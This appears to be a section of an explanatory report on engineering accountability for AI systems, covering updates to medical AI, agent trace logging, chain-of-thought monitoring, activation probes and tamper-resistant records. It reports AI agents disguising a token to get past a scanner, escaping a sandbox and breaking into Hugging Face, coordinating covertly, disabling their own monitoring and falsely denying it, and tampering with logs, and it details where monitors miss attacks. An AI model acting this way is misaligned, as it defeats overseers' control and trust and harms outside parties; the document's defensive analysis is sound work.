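The agency recommends a table that links every planned change to the methods for carrying it out and testing it, so these trace links are made before the change is carried out. The third part compares the changed device with the version before any changes, because small losses can add up. If each update could be one percentage point worse than the last at finding tumours, the device could be ten points worse after ten updates.

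In the FDA's example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows faster processing if accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model and makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so it doesn't need a new application. It would need one to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 version of the guidance explains when a change still needs a new application and includes a decision flowchart.

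Generative models may need different rules. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use them. The law firm Katten (2026) points out that manufacturers may have to monitor the foundation model underneath their product as well as their own model. An update by the foundation model's developer could change a medical device even if its manufacturer changes nothing.

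Aviation has been stricter. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered models trained in advance and frozen before approval, and excluded online learning.

The German accident insurers take a position between these two. DGUV Test's *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) allows machines to keep learning if this has no dangerous effect on safety functions. A robot could learn a faster way to stack boxes, but could not change the function that stops it when a person comes close. The principles give safety controls priority over the rest of the machine, much as the Simplex architecture does. They also require manufacturers to monitor how their products behave in use, because nobody can fully specify the environment in advance.

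### Freezing a model or letting it learn

The main argument for freezing a model is that evidence applies only to the weights it was gathered on. After each update, engineers have to repeat the proofs, rerun the tests and reset the thresholds of any monitor that reads the network's activations. The simulations that Vin and colleagues ran for their braking system took eight hours, and a model that changed every two hours would have gone through four versions in that time. Freezing also lets investigators reproduce a fault by feeding the recorded inputs to the same weights. DGUV Test warns that a system that learns in use needs continuous verification.

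But a frozen model can still become wrong, as the bank's model did in the recession. DGUV Test also lists reasons to let a system learn: the training data may have been incomplete, and operating conditions may gradually move away from those the designers expected. If every correction has to wait months for approval, the system keeps running with known faults in the meantime.

Whether a system should keep learning in operation depends largely on how soon reliable labels arrive and how much harm one bad version can do. Cursor gets a label within seconds, and a poor suggestion only briefly distracts a programmer. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system encounters real emergencies too rarely to learn from them, and one bad update could be fatal. The sepsis model falls in between because its labels arrive within days, but its own alerts distort them. For systems like this, engineers can collect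 data during operation, retrain the model separately, and release each tested version as a frozen model. Improvements then take longer to reach users, but the hospital knows which version it is running and has test results for it.

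## How can the actions of a language-model agent be followed?

A sepsis model turns a fixed list of inputs into one score, whereas an agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it and email the result. Its environment includes everything its tools can reach, so engineers can't describe its operating domain with a few limits on distance or weather.

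An agent acts through text and tool calls, and it is hard to write rules for these because the same action, such as deleting a folder, can be right in one task and disastrous in another. There is no single measurement for distinguishing the two cases. Tracing the model's internal computation also doesn't scale to whole sessions. An attribution graph explains one word of output after a short prompt, but the agent sessions collected for *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) had a median length of about 19,000 tokens, and the longest had 221,000.

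Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look ordinary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained an access token, so the model disguised the token and continued. OpenAI concluded that engineers have to check what a whole sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

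### Tracing a deleted file

An agent's execution trace is usually a tree. The user's request is the root, each model call branches off from it, and each tool call branches off from the model call that triggered it. Each of these events is a span in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs. Every span has its own identifier, its parent's identifier and the trace's identifier. The standard's conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the model, the number of tokens and the tool. Engineers can add other fields, such as the permission that allowed an action.

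In this invented example, a user asks an agent to free up space on a test server.

| Event | Parent | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Request from user 88 | "Free up space on the test server" |
| 2 | 1 | Model call, version 5.1 | Asks for a list of large files |
| 3 | 2 | Tool call, permission R4 (read) | Lists customers.db, 40 gigabytes, in the folder "old" |
| 4 | 1 | Model call, version 5.1 | Asks to read the folder's notes |
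| 5 | 4 | Tool call, permission R4 (read) | Returns notes from 2023: "Everything in here can go" |
| 6 | 1 | Model call, version 5.1 | Asks to delete customers.db |
| 7 | 6 | Tool call, permission W2 (write) | Deletes the file |

The next morning the tests fail because they need customers.db. An engineer searches the trace for the file's name and finds the deletion, event 7. Its parent, event 6, includes the full text the model received, including the outdated notes. The engineer also finds that permission W2 covers the whole disk, although the team had meant to allow changes only to temporary files.

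The notes are the likely cause, but their presence in the input doesn't prove that they influenced the model. To test this, the engineer can disconnect the deletion tool and repeat event 6 several times, since the model's output varies from run to run. If the model outputs a deletion request in 18 of 20 runs with the notes and 2 of 20 without them, the notes probably caused the original request. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it requires the same model version and the complete input, which a company may not want to keep for privacy reasons.

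### Following the data between agents

Event 5 isn't an ancestor of event 6 in the tree, although event 5's result led to the deletion. The tree records only which call started which, so investigators also need links that show where each call's data came from.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) supplies such links by extending PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. PROV's three basic classes are entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or programs responsible). Its relations include "used", which links an activity to its inputs, and "was generated by", which links data to the activity that produced it. PROV-AGENT adds AI agents, tools, model calls, prompts and responses, so they appear in the same graph as ordinary computations. Engineers add a short annotation to each tool's code, much as in mltrace, and a wrapper around the language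 model records each prompt and response.

One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next one, and another program scores them. An agent built on GPT-4o then chooses a setting, based partly on its earlier choices. One bad choice can therefore affect all the later layers, possibly thousands of them.

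If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can follow the graph back to the prompt, the response, the scores and the sensor data. If the scores were already wrong, the fault came from the physics model or the sensors. If they were right, the engineer can read the agent's response to see how the agent went wrong. The engineer can also follow the graph forwards to find the later layers that the choice affected.

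Souza and colleagues showed that their system can answer such questions, but they used a workflow that imitates the real one because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation wasn't finished. They didn't measure how often the graph leads engineers to the right cause. Their first version records only an agent's name and identifier, so engineers would have to add the version of each tool themselves.

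### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning may reveal the purpose of an action that looks harmless in the trace. For example, the model that disguised the access token wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two properties of a model's written reasoning in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. If a model multiplies 17 by 6, adds 5 and writes only "the answer is 107", the text is legible but covers none of the calculation. They used a language model as the grader and found in October 2025 that several leading models scored high for both properties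 on difficult benchmarks.

High coverage shows that the written reasoning is enough to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. Emmons and colleagues say their method doesn't replace tests with models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

The scores can change from one model to the next. In December 2025, OpenAI published its own evaluations of how much written reasoning reveals. By September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), its evaluations of a new model, Astra, had found that the reasoning could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that this source of evidence was fragile. Reasoning might become less informative after some kinds of training, or if the model has information about the monitoring. Models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words would leave less to read. Developers therefore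 have to measure legibility and coverage again for every new model.

A person can't read millions of sessions, so companies use a second language model as the monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitors its own coding agents this way. Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed. It checked actions only after they had been taken, so it could not stop them.

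### Classifiers that read activations

A second language model is expensive. If it is as capable as the first, it can double the cost of running the system, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They describe a cheaper monitor that Google DeepMind has put into use, the activation probe. This is a small classifier that uses the activations the main model has already computed. The simplest kind calculates

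p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers train it on examples with labels, such as harmful and harmless requests.

The difficult part is combining the scores of many tokens. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten form a harmful request and score +5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so a probe that averages all the scores raises no alarm. A probe that averages every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result gets +5 and raises an alarm. But a long prompt also contains more runs that might score high by chance. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tried used the highest-scoring tokens and flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

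The probes were tested on prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe in the table below uses a weighted version of the ten-token method. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short, ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
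| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. It did about as well or better on most tests, but it missed about twice as many of the attacks that were disguised or spread over several messages. A combined system can use the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and run the language model otherwise. When the language model ran on 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

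These probes check users' prompts, not an agent's actions. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built one for agents. It has about 350,000 parameters, while the model it monitors, Beam, has 501 billion. The probe updates a running summary at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers divided sessions into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk separately so that the probe could learn to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it.

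The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7%, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The comparison favours the probe because the same automatic procedure produced both its training labels and the test labels. Three text monitors did better than the probe on single requests outside an agent session when few false alarms were acceptable.

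The probe also flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%), whereas the text monitors flagged at most three. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were harmful, the probe would raise about 56 false alarms for every harmful session. Running the probe on a separate processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once. Running it on the main model's processors reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

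Such a probe can mark the suspicious part of a very long session for an investigator, but its score is weak evidence of a cause. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from information found in a network's activations, since the model may not use it. Alfano and colleagues also did not test the probe on a model that tries to evade it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was to find and exploit flaws in software, and they were looking for the answers online. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving each other messages on a server meant for installing software. The timeline comes from two OpenAI documents, a technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident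 and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Agents' activity | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Leave messages on the server | |
| 26 May | Reach the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to the server | An alert about network scanning leads responders to the evaluation, but they let it continue |
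| 4–5 July | Overload the server | After an alert, responders discover the administrator access and take the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Rebuild the message board and regain internet access | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | After an alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

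OpenAI connected the first break-in to its own agents nine days after it happened and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the messages. Conventional security tools worked and raised the alerts in June and July, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were.

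OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had already used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so this is little evidence of how well the monitors would detect other kinds. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

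The incident also shows why traces need links between agents and identifiers for permissions. Many of the agents shared one credential for the server, so they would be indistinguishable in a log that identifies users by credential. In one case, an agent stopped because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO", and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The first agent's trace would contain the message, but an investigator would need a link like those in PROV-AGENT to find out which agent wrote it, and why.

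OpenAI also found that the tests were part of the cause. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside check, but its three investigators spent only six days in total at the company.

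Outside researchers made a second incident public, documenting more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a German-language wiki about programming, beginning in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and chose not to disclose the case because it resembled others it had already described.

### Records that the agent can't change

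OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents, introduced after the case of the disguised token, checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI repeated earlier incidents, this monitor and other new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the agent had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out before running. Severity in such cases depends partly on luck, so a record of attempted actions is as important as a record of completed ones.

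An agent can also change the monitor itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't done so.

Engineers should keep the records, and the software that writes them, where the agent has no permission to change them. The program that carries out a tool call can write the log entry itself and send it to a separate system, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's account. A chain of hashes can then expose later edits. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its monitors read.

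*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep specified information about agents and give it to investigators on request. For the false denial in October, the useful record would be a log of changes to the monitoring software, kept under a separate account. An investigator could check the agent's answer against that log without having to trust the agent.
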